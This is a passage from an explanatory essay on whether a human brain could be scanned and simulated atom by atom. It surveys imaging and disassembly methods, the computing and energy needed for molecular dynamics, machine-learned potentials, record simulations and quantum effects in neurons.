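Seeing a feature ten times smaller just as clearly requires a dose 10,000 times larger. The same reasoning applies to X-rays. Researchers have used X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs an image from many overlapping diffraction patterns, to show dendrites, nuclei and mitochondria, all far larger than atoms, in stained brain tissue embedded in resin. The doses in *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* (2025) reached 3.8 × 10^8 grays. A gray is one joule per kilogram, so this is about 140 times the energy needed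 to boil away the same mass of ice-cold water, though the tissue received it gradually and was kept very cold. Cooling helps. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that vitrified tissue can take a thousand times the X-ray dose of unfrozen tissue without structural changes, but by the formula above, that increase improves resolution less than sixfold.

### What electron tomography has shown in brain tissue

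Work on frozen brain tissue has improved quickly. Glynn and colleagues froze mouse brain within three hours of death and used ion beams to carve pieces from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Their images show synapses, along with the small sacs that hold neurotransmitter and the protein strands that cross the gap between neurons. They could reach sub-nanometre detail only by averaging repeated structures. *Cryoprotectants-assisted plunge freezing of thick brain tissue specimens for targeted physiologically relevant cryo-imaging in situ* (2025) also relies on averaging to turn tomograms (3D images) into detailed protein structures, which at best show single amino acids, the building blocks of proteins.

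Cryo-electron microscopy can usually image less than 1 per cent of the volume of a single cell, according to *Islet ultrastructure*. The slices have to be about 100 to 200 nanometres thick for electrons to get through. In September 2026, *Ghost Neuron preparation unlocks high-resolution structural mapping of intracellular architecture in axons* still described the technique as limited to small or thin specimens unless an ion beam thins the sample first. For *Cryo-electron tomography reveals coupled flavivirus replication, budding and maturation* (2026), a study of infected mouse brains, researchers trimmed a frozen sample to a block of 100 by 20 by 30 micrometres before thinning it. A human brain would make about 20 billion blocks of that size.

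Thinning with an ion beam also destroys most of the tissue. Glynn and colleagues cut a longer strip of hippocampus into sections about 5 micrometres thick. Thinning a section to 150 nanometres removes 97 per cent of it, and the removed tissue can never be imaged. This loss does not matter for studying typical synapses, but it rules the method out for copying a particular brain. The team also lost 16 of 186 sections while moving them between microscopes.

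A diamond knife wastes much less tissue and can cut frozen samples into ribbons as thin as 40 nanometres. Few laboratories use one, because cutting distorts the tissue and the sections often fail to stick to their supports. Taiki, Gnaegi and colleagues (2026) worked on the adhesion problem in *Improving adhesion and targeting of adherent areas* and increased the output. Even with perfect cutting, a human brain in slices 150 nanometres thick would cover about 8,000 square metres, more than a football pitch, and the microscope would have to examine all of it at atomic resolution.

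Perhaps the scanner could recognise molecules without seeing their atoms. Averaging has already provided atomic structures for many proteins. Software could find each protein in the tissue, work out which way it faces, and fill in its atoms from a library, producing a record much like Merkle's list of molecules. This works best for large, dense structures such as ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. It is already difficult at the synapse, where Glynn and colleagues could see something tethering the sacs of neurotransmitter to the membrane but could only suggest that it might include the protein Munc13-1. Most neurotransmitters would be even harder to recognise because they are far smaller than any protein. A library structure also wouldn't show whether a particular protein carries an added phosphate group, a handful of atoms that cells use to switch proteins on and off.

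### Taking tissue apart, ion by ion

Atom probe tomography comes closer than any other method to producing a list of atoms. The operator shapes the material into a needle with a tip less than 150 nanometres across and applies a few thousand volts. Because the tip is so sharp, the electric field there reaches about 10^10 volts per metre, which is strong enough to pull atoms off the surface as ions. Laser pulses can control when they leave. A detector records where each ion lands, which shows where on the tip it came from, and its flight time, which gives its mass relative to its charge. The order in which the ions arrive gives their depth in the material.

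Atom probe tomography is well established for metals and semiconductors. Zhang, Aota and colleagues (2025), in *Atom probe tomography of hydrated biomacromolecules*, tried it on ferritin in frozen salt water and collected 69 million ions from one needle-shaped sample. But the water came off mostly as small clusters of molecules and the protein as fragments, many of them hard to identify. One group of ions had the right mass for iron-56, but the iron-54 that should have accompanied it was missing, so the ions were probably fragments containing carbon and oxygen. The ferritin's protein shells had already been destroyed during preparation, because the team plunged the solution into liquid nitrogen, which cooled it too slowly to prevent damaging ice crystals.

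They also ran pure water frozen under high pressure through the instrument, and take this as a sign that it could analyze intact proteins. Even with better freezing, a brain would need more than 10^17 needles, assuming generously that each ion is a fragment of ten atoms. The team's faster method could make five to seven needles in six to eight hours, the time an older method took to make one. Most of the tissue around each needle is lost in the shaping, and the detectors miss some of the ions that come off the needle.

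### Probes and magnets

Scanning probe microscopes include the atomic force microscope, which measures the force between its tip and a surface, and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which measures a small electric current between the tip and the surface. Both can show single atoms on clean, flat, hard materials, but frozen brain tissue is soft, uneven and a poor conductor of electricity.

The tip also senses only the top layer of atoms. Merkle proposed exposing new surfaces by repeatedly fracturing the frozen brain, since very cold tissue breaks cleanly, with little loss of information. Reaching every atom would then require stripping those surfaces layer by layer. A human brain divided into layers 0.2 nanometres thick would have a total layer area of about six square kilometres, and the tip would have to cross all of it in steps smaller than an atom.

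Magnetic resonance force microscopy can image below a sample's surface and leaves the sample intact. It combines the principle of a hospital MRI scanner with a very sensitive spring. The nuclei of some atoms, including hydrogen, behave like tiny magnets. The researcher fixes the sample to the spring and brings it close to a magnet whose field changes sharply over a few nanometres. Radio pulses flip only the nuclei in a thin curved slice, where the field strength matches the pulse frequency. Each flip reverses the force on the spring, so flipping the nuclei twice in each cycle of the spring's natural motion makes it vibrate. The researcher moves the magnet and repeats the measurement, and a computer can then work out where the nuclei are.

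Researchers have used it to detect the magnetism of a single electron, to image the hydrogen in a single tobacco mosaic virus, and to reach sub-nanometre resolution in one dimension. Prumbaum, Degen and Eichler (2025), in *From Cantilevers to Membranes*, nevertheless say that after more than thirty years it has not revealed biological structures at near-atomic scale. One reason is that so few nuclei give a very weak signal. Their random fluctuations are stronger than their average magnetism, so the instrument measures how much the force varies. The uncertainty in that measurement is proportional to

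√(2 / (T/τ − 1))

where T is the measuring time and τ is the time the nuclei take to settle into a new random arrangement. Once T is much longer than τ, halving the uncertainty takes four times as long.

Prumbaum and colleagues propose to save time by using several radio frequencies at each position, measuring only some of the points and using software to fill in the rest. In their simulations, these changes and a better spring cut the scanning time by up to a hundredfold. Their test object was a ball 40 nanometres across, and a human brain has the volume of about 4 × 10^19 such balls.

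Other groups use a flaw in a diamond crystal as the magnetic sensor. The flaw is a nitrogen atom next to a gap where a carbon atom should be. The review *Single-molecule Scale Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy using Nitrogen-Vacancy Centers in Diamond* (2025) reports that this method has imaged ferritin inside cells at a resolution of about 10 nanometres. That is roughly the width of one ferritin molecule, so the images can show where the protein is but not its atoms.

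### Disassembly by tiny machines

None of these instruments looks likely to scale up to a brain, so people who take the idea of an atomic record seriously usually assume it would be made by machines that do not exist yet. In the approach Sandberg and Bostrom call nanodisassembly, molecule-sized tools would remove one molecule or atom at a time from the frozen brain and record its type and position.

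Merkle worked out how many machines this would take, basing their speed on living cells. A ribosome needs about 10 seconds to build a protein, so he allowed 100 seconds to analyse, repair and move each protein, and one second for each lipid molecule. The whole brain would take 3.2 × 10^23 seconds of machine time, so 3.2 × 10^15 machines would finish in about three years. Together they would weigh between 5 and 53 grams. Each would handle about 0.4 cubic micrometres of tissue. Robot arms in eight sizes, from one metre to 100 nanometres, would deliver the tissue, with larger arms breaking off pieces and passing them to smaller ones. Merkle again left out the water. If each water molecule also took a second, the job would need about 125 times as many machines, which would still weigh only a few kilograms.

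The numbers are not absurd if the machines can be built, but they are calculations about an imagined machine, and Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the chances were hard to judge without a detailed design. Large molecules probably would not come out in one piece. Removing single atoms means breaking bonds, and the atoms left behind may then rearrange or react with their neighbours before the machine has recorded them. Sandberg and Bostrom expected disassembly to need considerably more complex technology than building things atom by atom, because a disassembler has to handle whatever it finds rather than materials chosen in advance. Practitioners in the survey by McKenzie and colleagues rated molecular nanotechnology almost as likely to prove feasible as whole-brain emulation, but they have a stake in the answer. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a machine on even a speck of tissue.

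### A perfect scan of a dead brain

Even if one of these methods produced a perfect list of atoms, the list would describe a preserved brain, and a simulation that started from it would show no brain activity. Before running the model, someone would have to edit the list to remove the antifreeze and the chemical bridges, put back the missing water and mend any membranes that ice had torn. Merkle's plan included a separate stage for this, in which computers work out what the healthy tissue was like, and he allotted 10^37 logic operations to it. Writing this software would require a great deal of knowledge about healthy cells, which weakens one of the main attractions of the atomic-scale route, that it seems to require so little biology.

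A scan may also miss how ions were distributed in the living brain. A living neuron pumps sodium out and potassium in, and uses the resulting imbalance to produce its signals. Within minutes of the blood supply stopping, the pumps run short of energy, the ions leak back and the synapses release large amounts of neurotransmitter. Sandberg and Bostrom add that a scan may miss calcium levels, the number of sacs a synapse has recently emptied, and chemical messengers that were drifting between cells. Since memories can survive several minutes without blood flow, they are unlikely to depend on the exact distribution of ions. A program could probably reset the ions to normal levels, one compartment at a time.

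Fast freezing preserves some events in progress. In 8 of 107 cases, Glynn and colleagues found sacs of neurotransmitter merging with the neuron's membrane. But they had removed and sliced the brain before freezing it, so they recorded activity in a slice in a dish rather than in a thinking animal.

An atomic simulation also has to know how fast each atom is moving, and in which direction. Freezing destroys this information completely, but the simulation can do without it. At a given temperature T, the velocity of an atom or molecule of mass m along any one direction follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of

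kT / m

where k is Boltzmann's constant. For a water molecule at body temperature, the typical speed along one direction is about 380 metres per second. A computer can draw a random velocity from this curve for every particle, and programs that simulate molecules commonly start in this way. In liquid water, collisions scramble a molecule's velocity in less than a picosecond, so the brain cannot be using it to store a memory. The uncertainty principle would in any case prevent anyone from measuring position and velocity exactly at the same time. Without velocities, Sandberg and Bostrom's 31 bytes per molecule become 17.

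The random velocities would give the model one of the many states the brain might have been in, not the one it was in. This should be good enough for an emulation that only has to match the brain to within the brain's own noise.

### Why not scan a living brain?

Scanning a living brain would avoid the damage from preservation and record the brain while it is active, but Sandberg and Bostrom list several obstacles. A living brain moves constantly. In cats, each pulse of blood shifts it by 110 to 266 micrometres and breathing shifts it by up to 950, distances about a million times the width of an atom. Any instrument outside the head would also have to image through some 15 centimetres of tissue.

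X-ray imaging at a resolution of 50 nanometres already exposes living cells to more radiation than they can tolerate. MRI is safe, but the random drift of water molecules limits its resolution in living tissue to about 7.7 micrometres, more than 30,000 times too coarse for atoms.

The remaining possibility is to put instruments inside the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom discuss a proposal for about 10^12 tiny machines that would settle in or on the neurons and record their activity, and a network of fibres that could carry 10^18 bits a second out of the head. The fibres would take up 30 cubic centimetres, about 41 per cent of the volume of the brain's blood, and might block blood flow if they ran through the vessels. The proposal was meant for monitoring neurons, a much smaller job than recording atoms. A single list of every molecule would take up 2 × 10^27 bits. Sending it at 10^18 bits a second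 would take about 63 years, and the molecules would have moved within picoseconds of the start.

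## How much computing would an atom-by-atom simulation take?

Once the atoms' positions have been scanned and their velocities assigned, a computer has to calculate how every atom moves. The usual method is molecular dynamics, which treats atoms as small balls, calculates the force on each one, moves them all a very short distance and repeats. Biologists use it mainly to study how proteins and membranes move. According to *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025), such simulations typically cover hundreds of nanometres and between a few nanoseconds and a few microseconds of simulated time. A simulation of a whole brain would have to cover about 15 centimetres, and capturing even a quick thought would take a large fraction of a second of simulated time.

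### One step of the simulation

The forces come from a force field, a formula that gives the potential energy of a group of atoms in any arrangement. In the most common kind, as *AMBERff at Scale* explains, the atoms are balls and the bonds between them are springs. A simplified version is

U = Σ k(r − r₀)² + Σ c(θ − θ₀)² + Σ (A/r¹² − B/r⁶ + Kq₁q₂/r)

The terms with k are for pairs of bonded atoms. Each bond has a natural length r₀, and stretching or squeezing it takes energy. The terms with c do the same for the angles between neighbouring bonds. The last bracket is for pairs of atoms that share no bond. These atoms repel each other strongly when they are very close, attract each other weakly when they are slightly further apart, and also attract or repel according to their electric charges, q₁ and q₂. Real force fields add terms for twisting around a bond. Chemists choose all the constants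 by fitting them to experiments and to quantum calculations on small molecules.

Each step of the simulation then goes as follows:

1. Calculate the force F on every atom from the slope of the energy, F = −dU/dx.
2. Move every atom from x to x + vΔt + FΔt²/2m, where v is its velocity, m its mass and Δt the time step.
3. Calculate the forces again at the new positions.
4. Change every velocity by the average of the old and new forces, multiplied by Δt/m.

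Most of the computing goes into calculating the forces between atoms. Comparing every atom in a brain with every other would take about 10^52 comparisons per step, so programs calculate short-range forces only between atoms within about a nanometre of each other. In water, each atom still has about 400 neighbours within that distance. Electric forces reach much further, and programs usually calculate the long-range part on a grid. This takes less arithmetic than comparing every pair, but all the processors have to exchange data with one another at every step.

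The time step has to be short because atoms vibrate quickly. An oxygen-hydrogen bond in water stretches and contracts about once every 10 femtoseconds (millionths of a nanosecond), so a simulation needs steps of about one femtosecond to follow it. In that time, a water molecule at body temperature typically moves 0.0004 nanometres along any one direction. Many programs hold the bonds to hydrogen rigid and take steps of 2 femtoseconds, which halves the number needed. However, *Researchers confirm method used in water simulations can cause errors*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reports that researchers there found that steps this long can make simulated water inaccurate. *Getting the matrix of life right* (2025), from the laboratory's computing facility, the OLCF, gives more background. The related paper concerns a failure of equipartition, the rule that heat spreads evenly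 over the different ways a molecule can move. Most of the atoms in a brain belong to water, so an atomic simulation of a brain would have to deal with this problem.

### Where 10^43 comes from

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing for level 10 of their scale by multiplying three numbers. They allowed 10^25 molecules, 1,000 operations to update each molecule, and 10^15 steps for every second of the brain's time:

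10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 = 10^43 FLOP/s

FLOP/s, the usual measure of computing speed, means floating-point operations per second, where each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The table compares this estimate with Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for some of the other levels. The last column gives their 2008 forecasts of when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run each model as fast as a real brain.

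| Level | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Forecast made in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^3 | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^4 | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^4 | 10^27 | 2052 to 2100 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^6 | 10^30 | 2063 to 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 2111 to 2201 |

They gave no figure for the quantum level. The largest jump in the table is between levels 9 and 10, where the requirement grows by a factor of 10^13. The larger number of items accounts for a factor of 10^4, and shortening the time step from a microsecond to a femtosecond accounts for the other 10^9.

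The earlier date in each row assumes that computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers, and the later date assumes every 6.4 years, as it had for ordinary computers. A project with a billion dollars could start about 11 years sooner on the faster trend, or 19 years sooner on the slower one. So far the slower trend has been much more accurate. On that trend, a million dollars would buy 10^15 FLOP/s in 2023. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, then cost roughly $30,000 and could do 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so a million dollars actually bought about 2 × 10^15. On the faster trend, it would have bought 10^18 by 2019.

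The allowance of 1,000 operations per molecule also looks too small. Kutzner, Miletić and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of the GROMACS Molecular Dynamics Code to 65k CPU Cores*, timed a widely used program on a model of the scaffold of the human nuclear pore, a ring of about 1,000 proteins that controls what enters and leaves a cell's nucleus. The model had 204 million atoms, including the surrounding water. On 65,536 processor cores, the program simulated about 35 nanoseconds a day in steps of 2 femtoseconds, or about 200 steps a second. Each core handled about 3,100 atoms and ran at 3.1 billion cycles a second, so it spent about 5,000 cycles per atom on each step. A core can do several operations per cycle, and even a water molecule has three atoms, so the true requirement is probably at least ten times higher than 10^43. The lower figure is still enough to show the size of the problem.

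### Years and watts

Suppose someone connected 40 million chips as fast as the H100, which is very roughly all the AI computing in the world at the end of 2026. Together they could do 2.7 × 10^21 operations a second. Simulating one second of brain activity would take them

10^43 ÷ (2.7 × 10^21 per second) = 3.7 × 10^21 seconds, or about 120 trillion years

This is more than 8,000 times the age of the universe. The chips could not hold the model either. Together they have 3.2 × 10^18 bytes of fast memory, at 80 gigabytes each, and storing Sandberg and Bostrom's list of molecules would take about 100 million times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips are now the main hardware limits even for models built from neurons, at the scale of a mammal's brain.

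Better chips would help, but physics limits how much any ordinary computer can do with a given amount of power. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Suppose each operation erases only one bit, which is generous, because ordinary arithmetic on decimal numbers erases many. The simulation would then use at least

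10^43 per second × 2.9 × 10^−21 joules = 2.9 × 10^22 watts

This is over a billion times the roughly 2 × 10^13 watts that humanity uses, and about 170,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. No machine on the Earth's surface could get rid of that much heat. A computer that drew a megawatt could erase at most 3.5 × 10^26 bits a second. The forecasts of 2111 and 2201 therefore depend on price trends continuing far past this limit.

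Existing computers use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Kutzner and colleagues measured 367 kilowatt-hours for each simulated nanosecond of the nuclear pore. If the energy grew in proportion to the number of atoms, simulating one second of a brain would take about 1.8 × 10^29 kilowatt-hours, more than the Sun gives off in 50 years.

The brain runs on about 25 watts. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used this to estimate how much computing it does. Sending a nerve impulse one millimetre along an insulated axon takes about 5 × 10^−15 joules. If 10 of the 25 watts go to useful signalling, all the brain's impulses together can travel at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres a second. Merkle argued that a signal passes roughly one synapse per millimetre, so the limit on synapse operations is also about 2 × 10^15 a second. Combining this with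 other methods, he put the brain's power at between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second. An atomic simulation would need at least 10^27 times as many, because nearly all of its arithmetic would go to the jostling of molecules, which the brain doesn't have to compute.

### Can anything bring the cost down?

The Landauer limit applies only to computers that erase information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle it can use much less energy. Molecular dynamics suits such a machine unusually well because Newton's laws work both forwards and backwards in time, and a program that handles rounding carefully can run the update rule backwards to recover the starting positions.

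However, reversible circuits exist only as small experimental devices, and they save the most energy when they run slowly, so a builder would need more of them. Reversible computing also doesn't reduce the number of operations. If engineers could make a reversible processor from a million carbon atoms, with each processor doing a billion operations a second, they would need 10^34 processors. Their total mass would be about 200 billion tonnes, comparable to that of a mountain. Such a computer may be physically possible, but nobody can plan a project around it.

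Running the simulation a thousand times slower than the brain would require a thousandth of the power and a thousandth of the chips, but it would not reduce the total energy for each simulated second. At the Landauer limit, that energy is about as much as humanity uses in 45 years, so simulating an hour of thought would take about as much as humanity uses in 160,000 years.

A simulation on ordinary electronics would run slowly no matter how many chips it used. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the steps have to run in order. Adding chips allows the simulation to include more atoms, but it speeds up each step only up to a point. A chip running at 3 billion cycles a second takes about 330,000 femtoseconds per cycle. Even if it could finish a one-femtosecond step in a single cycle, the simulated brain would run about 330,000 times slower than a real one, and simulating one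 second would take about four days.

Real programs are much slower than that. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) reports tests of a leading molecular dynamics program on the world's largest supercomputers. With enough processors, the program reached about 1,000 steps a second for any number of atoms, with both a very simple force field and a more elaborate one. At that speed, the 10^15 steps in one simulated second would take about 32,000 years. Researchers have gone faster with a Cerebras chip the size of a dinner plate. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip* reports that the chip ran time steps more than 450 times faster than the supercomputer Frontier, in simulations of only hundreds of thousands of atoms. If a machine large enough for a brain could achieve the same speedup over 1,000 steps a second, one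 simulated second would take about 70 years.

The remaining hope is a better algorithm. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that shortcuts might drastically reduce the computing needed to update a model. The most successful shortcuts so far are coarse-grained models, which replace each small group of atoms with a single bead. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) uses a force field called Martini, in which a bead represents up to four heavy atoms and their hydrogens. The simulation runs about a thousand times faster because there are fewer particles and the forces between them vary more smoothly. However, the beads cannot show changes in a protein's local folding.

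Other methods remove even more detail. *Recent advances in modeling and simulation of biological phenomena* (Mathur, Miranda and Nunes-Alves, 2026) reviews simulations of the crowded interiors of cells. The largest and longest of them contained nearly 13,000 proteins and covered 200 microseconds, in steps of 20 nanoseconds. To do this, the researchers treated every protein as a rigid body and left out the water. They also had to use an earlier simulation of a single protein to set how fast proteins drift, and Mathur and colleagues question how well that calibration would carry over to others.

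A thousandfold saving would reduce the computing required from 10^43 to 10^40. Larger savings are possible, but each one makes the model coarser, so its builders have to know which details they can safely leave out. The atom-by-atom approach was meant to avoid the need for that knowledge.

### What balls and springs leave out

Even at 10^43 operations a second, the simulation would leave out much of the chemistry. Standard force fields treat bonds as perfect springs that never break, as *In pursuit of an accurate spatial and temporal model of biomolecules* points out, so no chemical reaction can happen. They also leave out electrons, according to Barca (2025). Each atom instead has a charge, which stays fixed in most force fields, whereas real electrons shift when a molecule's surroundings change.

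A brain can function only briefly without chemical reactions. The pumps that maintain a neuron's sodium and potassium levels get their energy by splitting a molecule called ATP. Synapses change strength partly through enzymes that attach phosphate groups to proteins. Neurons also load neurotransmitter into storage sacs using protons, which can hop from one water molecule to the next. With an ordinary force field, the simulated pumps would never complete a cycle. The model might produce some nerve impulses from the ions already in place, but it would then run down, as a brain does without a blood supply, and it could not learn.

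Reactive force fields let bonds form and break by making each bond's strength depend on the positions of nearby atoms, but they are slower. In the tests reported in *LAMMPS-KOKKOS*, no machine reached 100 steps a second with the reactive force field ReaxFF, whatever the number of atoms.

Electronic-structure methods use quantum mechanics to calculate what the electrons do at every step. The most widely used is density functional theory (DFT), which works with the overall density of the electrons instead of a full description of how they move together. The amount of computation in a conventional DFT calculation grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take a thousand times as much computation. More accurate methods usually take even more.

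The team that won the 2024 Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievements in supercomputing, used one of the more accurate methods. It calculated the dynamics of more than 2 million electrons on the Frontier supercomputer, at over 10^18 operations a second, according to OLCF's *Game changing quantum chemistry calculations push new boundaries of exascale frontier* (2024). In a much smaller test, described in insideHPC's *Exascale* (2024), a protein fragment of 1,496 atoms took 3.4 seconds per step on 1,024 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer) of a machine called Perlmutter. At that speed, with steps of one femtosecond, simulating one second of the fragment's motion would take about 100 million years.

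Size has since become less of an obstacle. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*, describe a version of DFT in which the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. A hundred million atoms is half the size of the nuclear pore model, and a brain has 10^18 times as many.

### Learning the forces

Machine-learned potentials are a compromise between force fields and quantum calculations. Researchers run electronic-structure calculations on many small groups of atoms and train a neural network or similar program to predict the energies and forces. The trained program then replaces the quantum calculation at every step of the simulation. If the training examples include bonds breaking, the simulation can include reactions. *FeNNix-Bio1* (2025), from GENCI, the French national supercomputing agency, describes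 one such model for drug design, where direct quantum simulation is still far too slow for large systems.

*UBio-MolFM* (2026) presents a potential that aims for the accuracy of DFT on biological systems of 100,000 atoms, and its tests include KcsA, a potassium channel from bacteria. The speed tests simulated boxes of water on a single Nvidia H20 chip. Two rival potentials ran out of memory beyond 15,000 atoms. A third handled larger boxes but ran at only about 0.03 steps a second with 100,000 atoms. *UBio-MolFM* was 8.3 times faster at that size, taking about four seconds per step. At one femtosecond per step, simulating a nanosecond would take about a month and a half.

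The cost depends heavily on the design. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling*, used a much leaner potential to simulate a magnetic crystal of iron and germanium. Their timings work out at nearly 900,000 operations per atom per step, some of which went on the atoms' magnetism. If brain tissue cost the same, the requirement for a whole brain would be

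10^26 atoms × 10^15 steps per second × 9 × 10^5 operations = 9 × 10^46 FLOP/s

Including the chemistry in this way would raise the computing requirement to 9,000 times Sandberg and Bostrom's figure, which was already out of reach.

A machine-learned potential is also no more accurate than the calculations it learned from, and DFT is an approximation. The potential may be inaccurate for arrangements of atoms unlike any in its training data. Many of these potentials include only the effects of an atom's close neighbours, which makes them poorly suited to neurons because neural signals depend on electric forces across membranes and beyond. *UBio-MolFM* includes a mechanism for longer distances because earlier tests had shown that large biological fragments need one.

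Errors in the forces can change what the molecules do. Mathur and colleagues describe a simulation of the interior of a human cell in which three enzymes that help break down sugar gathered into a temporary group. The researchers' choice among ordinary force fields affected which enzymes touched one another. Differences like this would be hard to detect in a simulated brain, except by noticing that it did not behave like a person.

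### The largest simulations so far

The largest atom-by-atom simulations have passed a trillion atoms, but all of them model simple, repetitive materials. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility reports simulating more than 466 billion atoms of room-temperature water on 9,261 nodes of the Frontier supercomputer, starting from 4.7 million copies of one small box of water. Another team simulated 1.23 trillion atoms of lead titanate on the supercomputer Aurora in 2025, according to a table of records compiled by Chen and colleagues. In 2026, Chen and colleagues reached 1.34 trillion atoms on a Chinese machine called LineShine, using 12.45 million processor cores. Their crystal measured about 3.0 by 2.4 by 2.4 micrometres.

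If a brain's atoms were divided equally among its neurons, that many atoms would be about a thousandth of one neuron's share. Each step of the largest simulation took about 24 seconds. It would take 75 trillion machines like LineShine to hold all the atoms of a brain. If each step still took 24 seconds and covered one femtosecond, those machines would need nearly 800 million years to simulate one second.

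The number of atoms in the largest simulations has grown quickly. In 2020, the largest simulation of water with a machine-learned potential had 679 million atoms, about 1/2,000 as many as the crystal. Growth is unlikely to continue at that rate, which would reach a whole brain's worth of atoms in about 25 years. Much of the increase came from potentials that need less computing. The water simulation needed about 65 million operations per atom per step, over 70 times as many as Chen and colleagues needed. The 2026 simulation also used every node of its machine. Being able to simulate more atoms would not increase the number of steps a simulation can run.

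*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) gives a much larger figure, for the steel of a nuclear reactor vessel. The simulation divided the steel into 708,600 blocks of 2 trillion atoms each, or 1.4 × 10^18 atoms in total, and ran on 7,086 nodes. Each node therefore handled 200 trillion atoms, far too many to store individually in its memory. Atoms in steel sit on a regular grid and mostly stay in place, so a program can avoid nearly all the work by concentrating on the few places where something changes. Brain tissue is mostly liquid and has no such grid.

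Simulations of biological molecules are much smaller, because every region is different and researchers have to build the model first. Kutzner and colleagues put the record at just over a billion atoms. Long simulations are even smaller. The longest all-atom simulations of cell interiors in Mathur and colleagues' review covered 35 microseconds and contained only 10 to 14 large molecules. They ran partly on Anton 2, a computer designed for molecular dynamics. In estimating the brain's computing power, Merkle allows about 100 milliseconds for a person to recognise an image, almost 3,000 times as long as those simulations covered.

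Nobody appears to have simulated a whole living cell atom by atom. The usual target is JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium about 400 nanometres across from which biologists have removed almost every gene it can live without, leaving fewer than 500. In 2023, Stevens and colleagues built a coarse-grained model of the entire cell, with 60,887 dissolved proteins, 503 ribosomes and its complete loop of DNA. Its 561 million beads represented more than six billion atoms. They had not managed to run the model by the time of publication, because the main simulation program had trouble with so many particles and with a DNA molecule that stretched across many processors. A more recent model in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* has half the cell's real diameter to keep the computing manageable.

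*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) combines several methods to simulate the same bacterium through its whole life cycle, as it copies its DNA, makes proteins, grows and divides. The model does not track atoms, and it averages over the movements of individual molecules. The computing took six days on two graphics chips, according to University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. The real cycle lasts 105 minutes, and the simulated one came within two minutes of that on average. At the 35 simulated nanoseconds a day that Kutzner and colleagues reached for the nuclear pore, an atom-by-atom simulation of the same 105 minutes would take about 500 million years.

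This is the best evidence so far about what it takes to simulate a living thing from its parts, and it is discouraging for the atomic-scale route. The team succeeded because they had years of measurements of the cell's reactions and could check the model repeatedly against experiments. A human brain also has more than 10^16 times as many atoms as the bacterium.

### The body and its surroundings

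Sandberg and Bostrom expected the simulated body and its surroundings to add very little to the computing required. When they wrote, an ordinary workstation could already run a model of the human body with 200 rigid bones and more than 300 ways of moving. They estimated that a more realistic body with about 600 soft, bulging muscles would take around 10^14 FLOP/s. They allowed several times as much for surroundings that seemed real to every sense, mostly for vision. Calculating all the sound waves in a room two metres on a side would take up to 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and simulating the sense of balance would take almost nothing. About ten H100 chips could supply all of this.

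Early emulations could manage with a simpler virtual world. Video games already provide usable sights and sounds, and a person could probably adapt to crude surroundings, though Sandberg and Bostrom thought they might feel confining. A newly started emulation might also need time to learn to control an unfamiliar body. If the brain ran slowly, its surroundings could too, which would take correspondingly less computing power.

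A brain simulated atom by atom would need some extra connections. A program would have to turn each signal from the simulated eyes into movements of ions at the cut end of a nerve, and supply the blood vessels with molecules of oxygen and sugar. These connections would involve only a small part of the model. Simulating an entire 70-kilogram body atom by atom would multiply the computing by about 50, a smaller increase than that between two neighbouring rows of the table of levels.

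## Does thinking depend on quantum effects?

An accurate simulation of the brain's chemistry needs quantum mechanics, because quantum mechanics determines how electrons form and break bonds. Some physicists and neuroscientists think it has a much larger role, and that thought or consciousness depends on the same effects that a quantum computer uses. Discussions of this idea often mix up three claims:

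- The brain's chemistry obeys quantum mechanics. So does all other chemistry, and nobody disputes it.
- Quantum chance influences some events in the nervous system. This happens in the eye and may happen at synapses.
- The brain keeps particles in coherent or entangled states for long enough to think with them. This is the disputed claim.

A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states, such as being in two places. Quantum coherence is the fixed relation between the parts of a superposition that lets them interfere, as overlapping waves do. Particles are entangled when they share one quantum state, so that measurements on them are correlated in ways that separate states could not produce. Contact with the surroundings destroys coherence, a process called decoherence. For example, if a water molecule bounces off a particle in a superposition of two places,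 the molecule's new path depends on where the particle was, and the particle then behaves as if it had been in one place or the other all along.

### Quantum chance in the nervous system

Light arrives in packets called photons, and whether a molecule in the eye absorbs a particular photon is a matter of quantum chance. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński point out in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that the retina can respond to individual photons. So in near darkness, a quantum event can determine whether somebody sees a faint flash.

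The evidence from synapses is weaker. In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that a quantum event triggers the release of neurotransmitter. They calculated that, at room temperature, a particle heavier than about six protons would show no noticeable quantum effects. Hagan and colleagues think this limit is much too low, but describe the debate as unresolved.

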